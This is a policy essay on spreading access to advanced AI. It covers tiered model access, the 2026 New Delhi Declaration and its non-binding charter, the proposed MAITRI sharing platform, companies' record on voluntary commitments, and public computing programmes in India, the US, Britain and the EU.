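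A third group would let almost everyone use advanced AI but restrict its most dangerous abilities. Fable and Mythos share the same underlying model, but Anthropic offered Fable to the public with strong filters and Mythos only to a small number of partners working on cyber defence. Believers in wide distribution can object that the filters also block harmless work, as Anthropic admits, and that the company decides who counts as trustworthy. Anthropic also expects people to find ways around any filter eventually, which believers in central control can cite against this approach. Whoever controls the unfiltered model also keeps the exclusive access that Davidson and his co-authors fear could enable a coup. They suggest sharing strong capabilities with several independent institutions and having auditors look for secret loyalties.

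This middle course seems the most practical way to limit misuse while the best closed models are still a few months ahead of the models anyone can download. It does very little to prevent the public from being cut off, since people still reach the model through one company's servers.

### Users, producers and people with a say

Much of this disagreement comes from treating three kinds of diffusion as one. Many people could use AI, produce it, or have a say in how others use and produce it. Each kind affects the risks differently.

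| Change | Cut-offs and price rises | Seizure of power | Misuse | Racing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many users | More people exposed | Little effect | Higher, but the provider can monitor it | Higher if their fees pay for faster development |
| Many producers | Lower | Lower where it needs exclusive access | Higher | Probably higher |
| Many people with a say | Lower if they can overrule the owner | Lower if they can block misuse by leaders | Depends on what they decide | Lower if they can enforce a halt |

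Even if many people use AI, their power can still be very unequal. Sharp and colleagues divide access to AI agents into whether people can get one at all, how good it is and how many they can run. The student in Lucknow might have one agent on a free plan, while the company she is negotiating with has a thousand better ones. Extra agents help most on difficult tasks, though the gain shrinks quickly if they all approach the task the same way. Still, one competent agent could help her claim a state benefit or compare loans, which richer people already hire someone to do. People with few alternatives are also likely to depend most on their agents, so an interruption would hurt them more.

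Having many AI producers protects against cut-offs only if the producers are independent. A hundred companies that build their products on the same model would all lose access at once if it were cut off, and competing models may run on the same cloud or make of chip. Independent producers would make cut-offs less damaging, but more parties could then misuse a dangerous model or refuse a halt.

People can have a say even when there is only one producer. Anthropic objected to the June order but agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe models, under "a statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Such a law would give Americans some influence over the next order, through the legislators who wrote it and the courts that reviewed it. Foreign users, whom the June order targeted, would have none unless their governments had negotiated it.

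## The New Delhi charter and other voluntary commitments

Foreign governments had no part in the US government's decision to cut their citizens off from Fable in June 2026, and most of them have little to bargain with. An international summit is one of the few places where they can ask for better terms. The New Delhi Declaration has more endorsers, including the United States and China, than any earlier AI summit text, but it doesn't oblige any of them to share chips, datasets or models.

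### What the signatories agreed to

The declaration devotes one sentence to the Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI. In the text published by India's Ministry of External Affairs, the signatories "take note of" the charter as a "voluntary and non-binding framework". Its stated purposes are to promote access to basic AI resources, support innovation that suits local needs and strengthen AI ecosystems, while respecting national laws.

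A government that adopts a text accepts it as its own position, even if no court can enforce it, while one that takes note of a text acknowledges only that it exists. The UN General Assembly confirmed in 2001 that "takes note of" in its documents means neither approval nor disapproval. The New Delhi summit was not a UN meeting, but many of the same foreign ministries sent delegates and would have known the difference between the two terms.

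Diplomats often "take note" of a text when they can't agree on anything stronger. In December 2009 a few countries, including Bolivia and Venezuela, refused to adopt the Copenhagen Accord on climate change, so the UN conference took note of it instead. A year later, in Cancún, governments put its main promises into a formal decision. A text that governments have only noted can still matter. But the Copenhagen Accord included a promise of $100 billion a year for poorer countries by 2020, so everyone could see when donors missed the deadline. The New Delhi Declaration contains no funding figure or deadline, and the words "compute" and "chip" don't appear in it.

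The signatories likewise took note of most of the summit's other products, including a collection of successful uses of AI, a network of scientific institutions and a set of principles for retraining workers. They did say they "remain committed to" advancing their "shared aspirations".

The declaration that governments adopted at the summit only took note of the charter, but some later descriptions make the charter sound stronger. *Can AI Resources Be Democratized?* (Singh and Garg, 2026), a Carnegie India podcast, presents it as a "collective commitment" that was "adopted in the summit's final declaration". Saurabh Garg, the Indian official interviewed, chaired the working group behind the charter.

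Press reports also disagree about how many governments endorsed the declaration, mainly because some joined late. On 20 February India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, put the number at more than 70, compared with about 60 at the previous summit, according to Outlook Business' *AI Impact Summit 2026 Concludes* (2026). A day later the count was 88, made up of 86 countries and two international organisations, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026). IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) reported on 24 February that Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala had raised the total to 91. Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (2026) gives 89 countries and the European Union, which matches the total of 91 if it left out the UN agricultural fund. The foreign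 ministry's list has one more country, for a total of 92.

Nigeria and South Africa are not on the list. South Africa was the only African country where the Oxford researchers found AI chips for rent, and Nigeria ranks highest in Africa for compute demand on an index presented at the summit.

The weak wording may have helped to attract signatures. The United States and Britain refused to sign the statement from the Paris summit of February 2025, which called for more accessible AI to reduce digital divides, but both endorsed the New Delhi text. They had other objections to the Paris statement, so its language on access may not have been why they refused. The United States, whose companies own most of the world's AI compute, signed the New Delhi declaration on sharing AI resources without committing to share any.

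Observers disagreed about whether this was progress. In *The India AI Impact Summit, Beyond the Headlines* (2026), the Takshashila Institution, an Indian think tank, welcomed the declaration's attention to diffusion and openness. The digital-policy researcher Marília Maciel saw a retreat from even modest collective ambition, according to Digital Watch's *The New Delhi AI Summit between inclusion and fragmentation*. She objected that India had moved many of its priorities into working groups and voluntary schemes, when the field already had too many of both.

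India also sought access by joining Pax Silica on 20 February. This American-led alliance on semiconductor supply chains includes Japan, South Korea, Britain and Israel. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) describes it as a way to counter Chinese AI efforts. Maciel thinks membership may bring India investment and technology but also tie AI more closely to rival blocs. A country outside such an alliance would have to rely more on general promises like those in the declaration.

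### How the working group's plans shrank

Seven working groups prepared the summit. India, Egypt and Kenya co-chaired the group on "democratizing AI resources", which included more than 30 countries. Singh and Garg describe it as bottom-up, with an agenda based on consultations rather than on the positions of the countries that lead in AI.

The Government of India's *Administrative Circular for the 1st Virtual Meeting* (2025), the group's first paper, was sent out for a meeting on 6 November. It warned that the "uneven concentration" of compute, data, models and skilled people could leave many countries behind, particularly in the Global South. It mentioned shared compute hubs as one way to spread the benefits. It also asked how countries could pool AI infrastructure, and what advanced economies, technology companies and development institutions could do to make models and infrastructure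 affordable.

The group met again in Bhubaneswar in December, according to the reference page *India AI Impact Summit 2026*. As late as 10 February, the Press Information Bureau's *Democratising AI in India* (2026), a government briefing, listed making AI resources accessible and affordable "as global public goods" among the group's objectives.

The declaration published eleven days later has none of this language about concentration, the Global South, public goods or shared compute hubs. Pooling remains only in the passage on science, where the signatories take note of a voluntary network of research institutions. American opposition to global AI governance, which Kratsios expressed at the same summit, is a plausible reason for the change. Some of the working group's ideas would also have been expensive for the countries and companies that were supposed to share.

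The declaration does not include the text of the charter, and official descriptions of it are short. NeGD (2026), an Indian government agency for digital services, says the charter promotes wider access to computing resources, datasets and AI models. The descriptions do not specify who would provide these, how much they would provide or what a country could do if it received nothing. The charter seems to be a statement of aims, although its full text may be more specific.

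### MAITRI

The working group also planned a platform called MAITRI, which means "friendship" in Hindi and stands for Multi-Stakeholder AI for Trusted and Resilient Infrastructure. Garg described it at a summit session recorded in Digital Watch's *Building Public Interest AI Catalytic Funding for Equitable Compute Access* (2026). The platform would cover compute, open-source models, and datasets that countries can share under their national laws. Countries could adopt the parts they wanted and adapt them. Like the charter, the platform would be voluntary and non-binding, and the declaration doesn't mention it.

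Garg said the group had looked at ways to use existing computing resources more fully and to reduce transaction costs. If a public cluster of 1,000 chips stands idle 40% of the time, it has

1,000 × 8,760 hours × 40% = 3.5 million

spare chip-hours a year. A researcher in another country can't use them unless she knows that they exist and can agree terms with the owner. A shared directory with a standard contract could solve both problems without anyone buying a new chip, though Garg did not give this much detail about how MAITRI would work.

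Those spare hours would more than cover Africa's current needs, on one estimate. Shikoh Gitau, a Kenyan technology executive, told the session that the continent needs 2.5 million GPU-hours a year (one GPU-hour is an hour's work by one AI chip) and has access to about 5% of that. About 285 chips running continuously for a year could supply the full amount, and the Colossus 1 data centre could supply it in under nine hours. The Press Information Bureau implies a world average price of about 195 rupees per GPU-hour, which would make the yearly bill roughly $5 million.

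The estimate is low partly because it reflects the work Africans are ready to do now, and Gitau expects the need to reach 7.5 million hours over three years. The estimate also can't include much training of large models, since SK Telecom's A.X K1 alone took up to 2.7 million chip-hours. But a specific figure gives a potential donor something to agree to. Gitau said her figure had helped in negotiations with the UN Development Programme in Italy over 1.5 million hours.

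Other speakers doubted that sharing chips across borders would work. Shaun Seow, who runs a network of Asian philanthropies, said that a delay of 50 to 100 milliseconds between India and Indonesia makes it impractical. The delay would be a problem for a single training run split between two countries, but it would hardly matter to a researcher who sends a job to one data centre and collects the results the next day. His other objection, that many countries require data to stay within their borders, is more serious. A Kenyan hospital, for example, might be unable to send patient records to idle chips in Bhubaneswar even if the chips were free to use.

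Martin Tisné, founder of the public-interest AI organisation Current AI, warned that new data centres could become "white elephants" if countries lacked data in their own languages and open-source software to use with them. MAITRI's plan to share datasets and models as well as chips partly addresses this problem.

A harder problem is giving owners a reason to list their chips on the platform. While chips are scarce, a commercial cloud company can sell its spare hours, so most of the voluntary offers would probably come from universities and governments. Vilas Dhar, who heads an American foundation, compared AI diffusion to "trickle-down economics", because it relies on the benefits of concentrated technology somehow reaching everyone else. He wanted new institutions to make sure they did. MAITRI could become one, but it would need staff and money as well as computing time.

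There is little sign of these so far. NeGD's *AI Resources Must Be Directed Towards Clearly Defined Public-Interest Outcomes* (2026) records that Garg launched a working report on access to compute at the same session. The report was open for comments. In May he said that the real work was only beginning. By early December 2026, MAITRI did not appear to have supplied any computing time, and no government appeared to have committed chips to it.

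### Other promises about access

The Paris charter on AI in the public interest of February 2025 has far fewer backers than the New Delhi Declaration, but they support the charter itself. About ten governments, including those of France, Germany, India and Kenya, promised to uphold its values and to identify what each could contribute to a global initiative. Current AI started at the same summit with $400 million in pledges. Tisné announced its first product, a piece of open hardware focused on linguistic diversity, a year later in New Delhi. So a small group with an organisation and a budget has produced a first product, though not yet a large supply of compute.

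The Global Digital Compact, which the UN General Assembly adopted in September 2024, is broader. Member states encouraged partnerships to give more people access to open models, training data and compute, and they asked the secretary-general for voluntary funding options. They also called for a scientific panel on AI and a regular global dialogue on governing it, and the Assembly set up both in August 2025. According to the Global Network Initiative, the next dialogue is due in May 2027, a month before the next AI summit in Geneva. The compact is no more binding than the New Delhi Declaration, but member states used it to assign follow-up work to a permanent institution. The New Delhi signatories referred only to "existing international and other initiatives", and Maciel criticised the summit for sidelining the UN's work.

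China has gone further and founded the World AI Cooperation Organization, the Shanghai-based body it had proposed. It has 29 participating countries, according to The Week's opinion article *The geopolitics of AI* (2026). Many members of the BRICS group of emerging economies have joined, but India has not. The organisation's purpose is dialogue and cooperation on AI governance, which does not necessarily include providing compute. When the BRICS leaders met in New Delhi in September 2026, they again called for access and cooperation, particularly for the Global South. MK (2026), in *BRICS missed the AI labs slow down warning. India should not*, called these promises familiar and objected that the leaders had done nothing to restrain frontier development.

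Companies made two promises of their own in New Delhi, known as the Frontier AI Impact Commitments. The Asia Group's *India's AI Trajectory from Consensus to Capability* reports that they promised to publish, by the next summit, anonymised, aggregated data on how people use AI, and to improve how they test models in different languages and cultures. Good data on use could show which countries are falling behind. But the companies can choose how to group the figures, and a national total would not show whether students in Lucknow had stopped using a chatbot when its free year ended.

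The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, from 9 November 2026, is mostly about safety. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, committed to outside testing "where appropriate" and to sharing alerts about serious incidents, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

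The table compares what supporters of each initiative are asked to do. The entries for the New Delhi charter and the Chinese organisation are based on public descriptions.

| Initiative | Who made a promise | Precise act | Money | Date | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Delhi charter (2026) | Nobody; 92 endorsers took note | None known | None known | None known | Nobody |
| Paris public-interest charter (2025) | About ten governments | Identify their own contributions | $400 million pledged to Current AI, a separate body | None for delivering resources | The governments themselves |
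| Global Digital Compact (2024) | UN member states | Set up a scientific panel and a dialogue; encourage partnerships on access | Voluntary, with no sum for AI | Review in the UN session that opens in September 2027 | UN General Assembly |
| World AI Cooperation Organization (2026) | 29 participating countries | Take part in dialogue and cooperation | None known | None known | Not known |
| New Delhi company pledges (2026) | Participating AI companies | Publish data on AI use; improve tests across languages | None | June 2027 for the data on use | Companies report on themselves |
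| Paris Call (November 2026) | Six countries and ten companies | Allow some outside testing; share incident alerts | None known | None | Outside testers, "where appropriate" |

Only the promise to publish data on AI use includes both a specific task for companies and a deadline. Companies are expected to report their progress through the Hiroshima framework, a G7 scheme in which they answer questions about their own practices. None of the six initiatives requires owners of computing power to supply a stated amount of it.

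### Have companies kept earlier promises?

The best evidence comes from safety commitments. In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House on matters such as outside testing, security and the labelling of AI-generated content. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang and colleagues, 2025) broke the commitments into specific checks and looked for public evidence that each company met them.

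The 16 companies scored slightly over 50% on average, and OpenAI scored highest with 83%. On protecting model weights from theft, the average was only 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

A company that scored zero may still have protected its weights, because the researchers counted only what companies had disclosed, and a security team has good reasons not to publish all its methods. But if the public can't tell whether a company has kept a promise, the promise does little to hold the company to account. Wang and her co-authors recommend that companies publish evidence outsiders can verify of how they meet each commitment.

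Companies did somewhat better on a promise with a clear deadline. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies agreed to publish policies on severe AI risks before the Paris summit in February 2025, and four more joined later. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, counted 12 companies with such policies in March 2025, a month after the deadline. That was 60% of the 20 signatories. The count covers only whether companies had published a policy, which is easier than following one.

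These results don't apply directly to access, since none of the promises involved giving compute to outsiders. But they suggest that companies are more likely to keep a promise if it is specific and easy to check, and the New Delhi charter, as officials describe it, is neither.

### From soft promises to law

Supporters of voluntary agreements often describe them as a first step. In their view, governments and companies get used to a practice, people come to expect it, and legislators eventually require it.

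This has happened with the safety policies that companies promised in Seoul. A few developers, starting with Anthropic in 2023, had written such policies on their own initiative. In September 2025 California passed SB 53, which requires large frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks and follow them, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The legislators noted in the law that major developers had already made publication an industry practice, but that not all reported consistently. New York passed its RAISE Act soon afterwards.

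The Seoul commitments were probably not the only cause of California's law, since the state had been debating AI safety legislation for some time, but they made the law easier to pass. Legislators could point to documents that companies had already published instead of inventing a requirement, and those companies had little to lose from a law that made competitors do the same. The state also did not have to wait for an international agreement.

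Foreign aid is a closer parallel because it involves giving something away, but it is less encouraging. In 1970 the UN General Assembly called on rich countries to spend 0.7% of their national income on aid by the middle of the decade. That target was far more precise than anything known about the New Delhi charter, but there is still no treaty that requires countries to meet it. According to the OECD, the main donors gave an average of 0.33% in 2024, and only Denmark, Luxembourg, Norway and Sweden reached the target.

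Britain put the target into national law in 2015, but the law lets ministers explain a shortfall to Parliament instead of making up the money. In 2021 the government cut aid to 0.5%. Campaigners have used the target to press governments for decades, and aid might have been lower without it. Still, countries with good reasons to keep their money mostly did so, even though everyone knew the target and could check whether they met it.

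Sharing compute raises similar problems. A company that publishes a safety policy gives up very little, but one that hands over scarce chips gives up sales or research. The people who would benefit mostly live abroad and don't vote for the legislators who could require the company to share. A voluntary promise therefore seems most likely to work if it is small as well as specific. Several cloud companies could together supply the 2.5 million hours that Gitau asked for at negligible cost, and a university in Nairobi could check whether the hours had arrived. A voluntary agreement seems much less likely to persuade them to give up a large part of the world's AI compute.

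## Public computing programmes

A government can give its researchers computing time without relying on company donations, by buying chips or renting them from a cloud company and offering the hours free or below cost. India, the United States, Britain and the European Union already do this, and California and a university in Cape Town are preparing to. These programmes have enough hardware to train useful models, but India's, one of the largest, has only about 2% as much as OpenAI used at the end of 2025.

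### From a budget to an hour on a chip

Britain spent £225 million on Isambard-AI, a supercomputer at the University of Bristol with 5,448 Nvidia chips, and researchers who win time on it pay nothing. India relies mostly on chips bought by cloud companies. These companies bid to supply each type of chip, the lowest bid sets the hourly price for that type, and the government pays part of the bill when an approved user rents one.

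A state that owns a machine also pays for the hours when nobody uses it. If the machine costs C, has N chips and lasts L years, and users keep a share u of the chips busy, then

cost per hour used = C ÷ (N × 8,760 × L × u)

Excluding running costs, Isambard-AI would cost about £0.94 per chip-hour over five years if every chip were always busy, and £2.36 if only 40% were.

Under the original terms of India's programme, cloud companies bore the cost of idle chips, which gave them a reason to delay installation. Inc42's *Over 17K GPUs Installed Under IndiaAI Mission* reported that one provider, E2E Networks, had all its promised chips ready on the first day. Another, Cyfuture, had switched on 80 of its 1,184 chips, although it had joined recently and had six months to supply the rest.

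If computing time is free, people ask for more than they need, and officials have to ration it through a queue or a committee. Charging for part of the cost discourages inflated requests but excludes researchers who have no budget.

### An applicant in India

The Indian cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024 with a budget of ₹10,372 crore (a crore is ten million), or about $1.1 billion, over five years. About ₹4,563 crore of this is for compute, according to *IndiaAI's Absorption Ceiling* (Tarry Singh, 2026). By early 2026 the programme's providers had offered more than 38,000 AI chips.

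A linguist at a university in Lucknow who wants to build a speech recogniser for Awadhi, a regional language, would register on the programme's website with her government digital identity. IndiaAI, the agency in charge, sets the eligibility rules. A researcher can qualify with 150 citations or an h-index of 5, meaning five papers each cited at least five times by others. A start-up needs official recognition, experience in AI and either ₹5 million in annual revenue or ₹10 million in funding, so a founder with only an idea does not qualify.

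The linguist then submits a technical plan, a description of the expected benefits and a draft bill. She wants eight H100s for 60 days, or 11,520 chip-hours. IndiaAI's *Ready Reckoner for Compute Users* lists eight linked H100s at ₹1,224 an hour in March 2026, or ₹153 each, so her bill comes to about ₹1.76 million. If the government pays its usual maximum of 40%, she pays the remaining ₹1.06 million, roughly $11,000.

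She would pay ₹92 per chip-hour for an H100, although the government advertises a price of ₹65. That is close to the price of entry-level chips, according to veda.ng, a little-known website that has checked the programme's figures against official documents. It is also close to the average price after subsidy. According to a government answer to the Rajya Sabha (2025), the upper house of parliament, the average winning bid was ₹115, or ₹69 after the 40% subsidy.

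Older chips can cost more than newer ones. A group of eight A100s with 40 gigabytes of memory costs ₹397 per chip, more than twice the price of the faster H100s, presumably because few companies wanted to supply it.

IndiaAI automatically approves requests for fewer than 5,000 chip-hours. The linguist could stay just under this limit by asking for eight chips for 26 days. Her full request must go to a committee, which takes applications from the 1st to the 25th of each month and publishes its decisions on the 10th of the next. If she applied on 25 March, she would have an answer on 10 April, but if she applied a day later, she would not have one until 10 May. After approval, she has 30 days to start using the chips or she loses them. IndiaAI says it audits use regularly.

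The linguist may also have to interrupt her work. Abhijeet Kate, a cloud consultant interviewed for *India's AI compute race* (Akshita Singh, 2026), called a seven-day limit on leases a serious risk for people adapting models. If the limit applied to her, she would have to renew her lease eight times in 60 days, saving her progress each time in case the chips went to somebody else.

### Idle chips during a shortage

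The official wait of two to six weeks is short by open-market standards, yet most of the programme's chips seem to have been idle. Takshashila Institution's *Democratising Compute in India* (2026) reports just over 300 users in February, with 15,114 of about 40,000 chips in use. The Economic Times gave a lower figure, which veda.ng repeats. According to a letter from IndiaAI to its providers, they had committed 33,099 chips. IndiaAI had assigned 12,638 of these to users, who were using 7,418, or 22% of the chips committed. TelecomLive's *Underused GPUs raise questions about IndiaAI capacity build-out* (2026) also puts use at a fifth. Takshashila's figure may include chips that users had reserved but not yet started using, since 15,114 is 38% of its total, the same share that IndiaAI had assigned in the letter's figures.

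In August a minister told parliament that the government had approved 237 projects for a total of 9.3 million chip-hours, according to *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026). About 1,060 chips could supply this in a year, less than 3% of the number on offer. The total probably leaves out the largest awards, which go to companies building general-purpose models. One such company, Sarvam AI, reportedly received 4,096 H100s for six months, or about 18 million chip-hours.

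A senior official admitted in October that there was "not enough uptake", Business Standard reported in *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026). Two weeks later, the newspaper described companies that couldn't get chips. In *Artificial intelligence's next big bottleneck in India is a very small chip* (2026), investors said a team could lose three months waiting for a delivery, and the payments company Juspay said suppliers had quoted it three to six months.

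Several things probably explain why chips stood idle while companies queued. Juspay is more than ten years old, so it doesn't count as a start-up under the programme's rules. Many new companies get free credits from commercial clouds in their first year, so they don't need to pay 60% of the bill under the programme. The available chips also don't suit everyone. Omprakash Subbarao, who runs a research and development body at the Indian Institute of Science, told Akshita Singh that many of them were better for inference than for training frontier models. Some chips on offer may not have been installed yet.

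The government has responded by taking over much of the providers' risk. In its latest bidding round, for 10,000 more chips, it plans to buy five years of computing time in advance and hand it out as people apply. If it bought every hour at the earlier average of ₹115, the cost would be

10,000 × 8,760 × 5 × ₹115 = ₹5,037 crore

which is more than the mission's whole compute budget. Providers would have a strong reason to install the chips quickly, but taxpayers would pay for any idle hours. They would also be tied to the same chips for five years. Companies that supply chips under the programme will probably be able to sell capacity to foreign customers at commercial rates too, so that they stay profitable until Indian demand grows.

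The mission has so far spent much less than planned. By 9 February 2026 IndiaAI had received ₹401 crore, under 4% of its five-year budget. It had promised far more in subsidies, about ₹1,326 crore according to IndiaAI's *Number of Our Users*. Parliament's Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology, which examined the ministry's spending, asked for an explanation of the low figure and criticised a 50% cut in the mission's funds for 2026–27. The new budget of ₹1,000 crore is half of what the government first planned for 2025–26, but 25% more than the revised figure for that year, according to the research organisation PRS. The government cut the budget after the mission had failed to spend it, so restoring the money wouldn't by itself bring more chips into use.

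Some Indian states have started their own programmes. Gujarat has one for government departments, institutions and selected start-ups, according to IANS's *Gujarat rolls out state-wide GPU framework to support AI projects* (2026).

### Pilots, factories and plans

In the United States, the National Science Foundation launched a pilot of the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) in January 2024. The pilot combines time on public supercomputers with donations from companies, including about $30 million worth of services from Nvidia and $20 million in cloud credits from Microsoft. Researchers and teachers apply with a short proposal and pay nothing. A federal task force had recommended spending $2.6 billion over six years, but by the end of 2025 Congress had not passed a law to make the programme permanent. By then the foundation had invited bids to run an operations centre, offering up to $35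 million over five years.

The European Union had chosen 19 "AI Factories" by October 2025. These are public supercomputing centres with staff who help researchers and companies use the machines. Small firms can get up to 5,000 chip-hours quickly and for free, while requests for more than 50,000, also free, get a fuller review. Some centres already have large machines, such as JUPITER at Jülich in Germany, which opened in September 2025 with about 24,000 Nvidia chips. CNAS lists another, a $97 million centre for health research in Galicia, as in development with no chips specified.

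The planned "gigafactories" would be much larger. In 2025 the European Commission originally proposed sites with about 100,000 advanced chips each, built jointly with private investors. According to Xinhua, the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, said in November 2026 that Europe planned seven gigafactories for about €30 billion.

Britain's AI Research Resource consists mainly of Isambard-AI, which opened fully in July 2025, and Dawn, a smaller machine in Cambridge. In August 2024 a new government shelved £1.3 billion of computing projects, including £500 million for the research resource. Within a year, the same government had promised to expand the resource twentyfold by 2030 and to spend up to £750 million on a supercomputer in Edinburgh.

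California's CalCompute is still at the planning stage. SB 53, the state's law on AI safety frameworks, also set up a group to design a public computing cluster, preferably at the University of California. The group's plan is due by 1 January 2027, and the project depends on funding from the legislature. New York has moved faster with Empire AI, a university consortium with more than $400 million in public and private funding that already runs machines in Buffalo.

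The African Compute Initiative at the University of Cape Town is still in development. According to CNAS, it aims to include at least five institutions by its third year, but it has not disclosed the number of chips or published detailed rules for sharing them.

| Programme | Money | Chips | Users | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IndiaAI | $1.1 billion over five years, including models, data and training | 38,000 offered | Just over 300 in February 2026 | Operating, with low use |
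| US NAIRR pilot | $2.6 billion proposed; much less provided | About 5,000 H100s' worth at the start | More than 400 research teams by 2025 | Operating |
| EU AI Factories | About €10 billion for 2021–2027, including supercomputers | 24,000 in JUPITER, the largest | Researchers and companies | Partly operating |
| EU gigafactories | About €30 billion | About 100,000 each in the original plan | None yet | Planned |
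| UK AI Research Resource | £225 million for Isambard-AI | 5,448 in Isambard-AI | Researchers and small firms | Operating and expanding |
| CalCompute | Depends on the state legislature | None yet | None yet | Design due January 2027 |
| African Compute Initiative | $4.2 million grant | Not disclosed | 100 planned for the first year | In development |

### Next to one company's compute

OpenAI used the equivalent of about 1.74 million H100s at the end of 2025. The table below compares this with the public programmes. It counts each chip in India's programme as one H100, which is only roughly right because some are faster than an H100 and others are much slower.

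| Public capacity | Approximate H100e | Share of OpenAI's compute |
|---|---|---|
| India, all chips offered | 38,000 | 2.2% |
| JUPITER | 24,000 | 1.4% |
| India, chips in use | 7,400 | 0.4% |
| Isambard-AI | 5,400 | 0.3% |
| US NAIRR pilot at the start | 5,000 | 0.3% |

These shares shrink unless governments keep buying chips. If OpenAI's compute quadrupled again in 2026, India's 38,000 chips would equal about 0.5% of it by the end of the year. *For People, Planet, and Progress* (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026) reports that at the New Delhi summit India announced a target of 100,000 chips by the end of 2026. Even with 100,000 chips, its programme would fall to 1.4% of OpenAI's compute.

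The gigafactories would be on a different scale. Suppose that each has 100,000 chips and that each chip is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, like Nvidia's B200. The seven sites would then have

7 × 100,000 × 2.3 = 1.6 million H100e

or nearly as much as OpenAI used at the end of 2025. But they don't exist yet, and Broadcom shipped more than this in chips for Google in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

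Europe's planned €30 billion, roughly $35 billion, covers several years and relies heavily on private investors. The five hyperscalers and SpaceX are together spending at a rate of $1 trillion a year, or about $35 billion every 13 days, though not all of it goes on AI. A government that wanted to match the leading companies would need to make AI one of the largest items in its budget. None of the programmes comes close to that, and most have more modest aims.

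### What researchers have made with public compute

A few thousand chips are enough to train a large model, though not one at the frontier. In September 2025 two Swiss universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, an open-weight model they had trained on the public supercomputer Alps. Its larger version has 70 billion parameters, or weights. Training it took about 6 million chip-hours on up to 4,096 Nvidia chips. OpenAI's machines at the end of 2025 could have supplied that many chip-hours in about three and a half hours.

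Apertus is well behind the best models of 2026, but its developers published far more about it than most companies do about their models. Anyone can download the weights and inspect the training data and code. This lets researchers check whether a test question was in the training data, or trace a mistake in Romansh to the texts the model learned from. About 40% of the training text was in languages other than English. The text covered more than 1,000 languages, some with too few speakers to interest a commercial developer.

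Before Apertus, the BigScience project produced the multilingual model BLOOM. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) cites the project as an example of developers using a public supercomputer to make a model that others can share. India's programme has helped produce two Sarvam models, with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters, and a multilingual model from BharatGen, a group led by IIT Bombay. All three are available to download.

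Public compute also helps outsiders test models if they can obtain the weights. A university with eight H100s can run many open-weight models and try to break their safeguards without asking the developer's permission. It would need the company's agreement to do the same with a closed model from OpenAI or Anthropic, however many chips it had. Public computing programmes therefore do more to support outside scrutiny when developers publish the weights of strong models.

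Some critics think governments are spending on the wrong thing. In *Why India's AI mission is funding the wrong half*, Sahdev (2026) argues that the price of a given level of AI ability is already falling quickly, while chips go out of date within a few years. He would rather India spent more on data in its many languages, which no foreign company is likely to collect. Subbarao similarly argues that "50,000 H100s will not save you if you have a thin training corpus".

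A linguist in Lucknow needs recordings of Awadhi speakers before she needs 60 days on eight H100s, but that doesn't mean she should wait for computing to become cheap. Chip rental prices rose in 2026, and a researcher who waits three years for a lower price loses three years of work. The low use of India's chips is a better reason to move some money to data, at least until more people are ready to use the chips.

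### Who wins the hours

India has given some developers far more support than others. The average project among the 237 received about 39,000 chip-hours, and Sarvam's reported award was more than 450 times that. BharatGen was promised ₹1,058.52 crore, according to Tarry Singh. This was about four times the next-largest award and more than the whole mission had received in its first two years.

Large awards may be fair. Hari Balaji of the consultancy EY India told Akshita Singh that the country should concentrate its subsidised chips on "a few deserving players", since small allocations can't produce a competitive large model. The government chose its first 12 model developers from more than 500 proposals, according to PIB, its press office. Subbarao worries that allocating time in the order people apply would favour institutions that already know how to write proposals. He would give researchers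 in language technology and AI safety a basic allowance with very little paperwork, and give start-ups more if they produced results. Neither man offers evidence that well-connected applicants have received time they didn't deserve, and the published totals don't show whether they have.

The government may receive shares in return for its largest awards of subsidised compute. Free Press Journal's *Centre May Take 1-2% Stake In AI Startup Sarvam* reports that it could take 1–2% of the company, which would be worth $15 million to $30 million at Sarvam's reported valuation of $1.5 billion. veda.ng, citing press reports, puts the subsidy at ₹98.68 crore (about $11 million), or 40% of Sarvam's compute bill. Outlook Business' *Govt Offers 100% Subsidy under IndiaAI Mission to Start-ups* reports that the government has also offered to pay the entire cost of training foundation models. If it paid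 all of Sarvam's bill, about $27 million, the stake would be worth roughly what the public had spent.

Takshashila proposes giving users vouchers to spend at any cloud company that meets common technical standards and, in return, requiring them to publish the models and datasets they make. This would spare users much of the paperwork, and later researchers could build on the results. Garrido-Merchán similarly argues that a shared resource is unstable if members can take from it without contributing. He bases this on the work of the economist Elinor Ostrom, who studied how communities manage shared fisheries and pastures. However, a strict publication rule might put off start-ups that hope to sell their models. At present, the model developers India has chosen keep the intellectual property.

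Even a successful recipient of public support may end up offering models built by others. Sarvam has announced a service that runs open-weight models, including some from China, prompting critics to ask why it had received public support. Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan, in *India Wants AI Champions,Where is Its AI Industry?* (2026), think the bigger problem is that the government picks champions without building an industry around them. Running foreign models on Indian machines could still help Indian users, because they would no longer depend on the foreign developers' servers.

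The programmes spread access to hardware more than control over it. Indian companies such as Jio, Tata Communications and Yotta own many of the machines in the IndiaAI programme, so public money is creating some domestic competition for American clouds. But the chips come from Nvidia, AMD, Intel, Amazon and Google, all American companies. JUPITER, Isambard-AI and Alps also use Nvidia chips. When a government buys more Nvidia chips, its researchers get a bigger share of the supply, but it also adds to the sales of the company that dominates the market.

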